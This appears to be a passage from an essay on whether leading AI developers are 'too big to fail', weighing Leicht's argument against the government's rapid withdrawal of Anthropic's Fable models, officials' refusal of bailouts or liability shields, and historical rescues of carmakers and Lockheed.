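Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains from seeming too big to fail even if it never gets a bailout. Lenders and business partners are more willing to sign long contracts with a company they expect the government to save. Its importance also protects it from restraint, because it can warn politicians that ending favourable policies would risk a stock market crash, harm the firms that depend on it and weaken the country against its rivals.

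The events of June are strong evidence against the broad version of this claim. A recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and by the company's account hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. Officials still removed its best models from the market at a few hours' notice. They acted because they feared the technology, so a company's claims about its own importance can backfire. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a weapon, a government will eventually believe it.

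However, it was fairly easy to be strict in this case. Fable had been available for three days, so few businesses could have come to rely on it, and they could go back to Anthropic's older models. In terms of the worked example, closing this "bank" caused little disruption. Shutting down a model that hospitals and payment systems had used for two years would be a much better test of strictness. The early return of Mythos to critical infrastructure suggests that officials would find that harder.

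Officials have also said they will not take on developers' losses or legal responsibility. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for the company. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, and Altman withdrew the idea. Leicht thinks the episode made a rescue less likely, because OpenAI had relied on leaving the expectation of one unspoken.

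In September 2026, Bessent told CNBC that the government would not give developers a "liability shield" for harm from their models (Pringle, 2026, *Scott Bessent*). He held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face breach and said the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to."

Bessent's position is to hold AI companies responsible for harm but impose few rules, leaving each company to decide how careful to be. The threat of lawsuits may encourage caution, but a developer that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals. This is one reason the companies' leaders had asked for common rules.

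A bailout may be unlikely for other reasons. Leicht points out that the government rescued carmakers in 2008 and 2009 because they employed many people in a politically important state, and rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 because the military needed it. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, and AI is unpopular with voters. Other companies could also take over OpenAI's data centres and staff, whereas a car factory is hard to use for anything else.

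The military argument could still favour a rescue, since Trump's officials describe leadership in AI as vital to national security. Sacks answered that the country needs AI but not any particular company. That is convincing if one developer fails because of its own mistakes, but less so if OpenAI's collapse also brings down its suppliers, lenders and rivals, as Leicht thinks it might. Sacks made his promise while OpenAI could still raise money, and a government facing the company's collapse would have the same reasons to break the promise as a bank supervisor who had promised to close a large bank.
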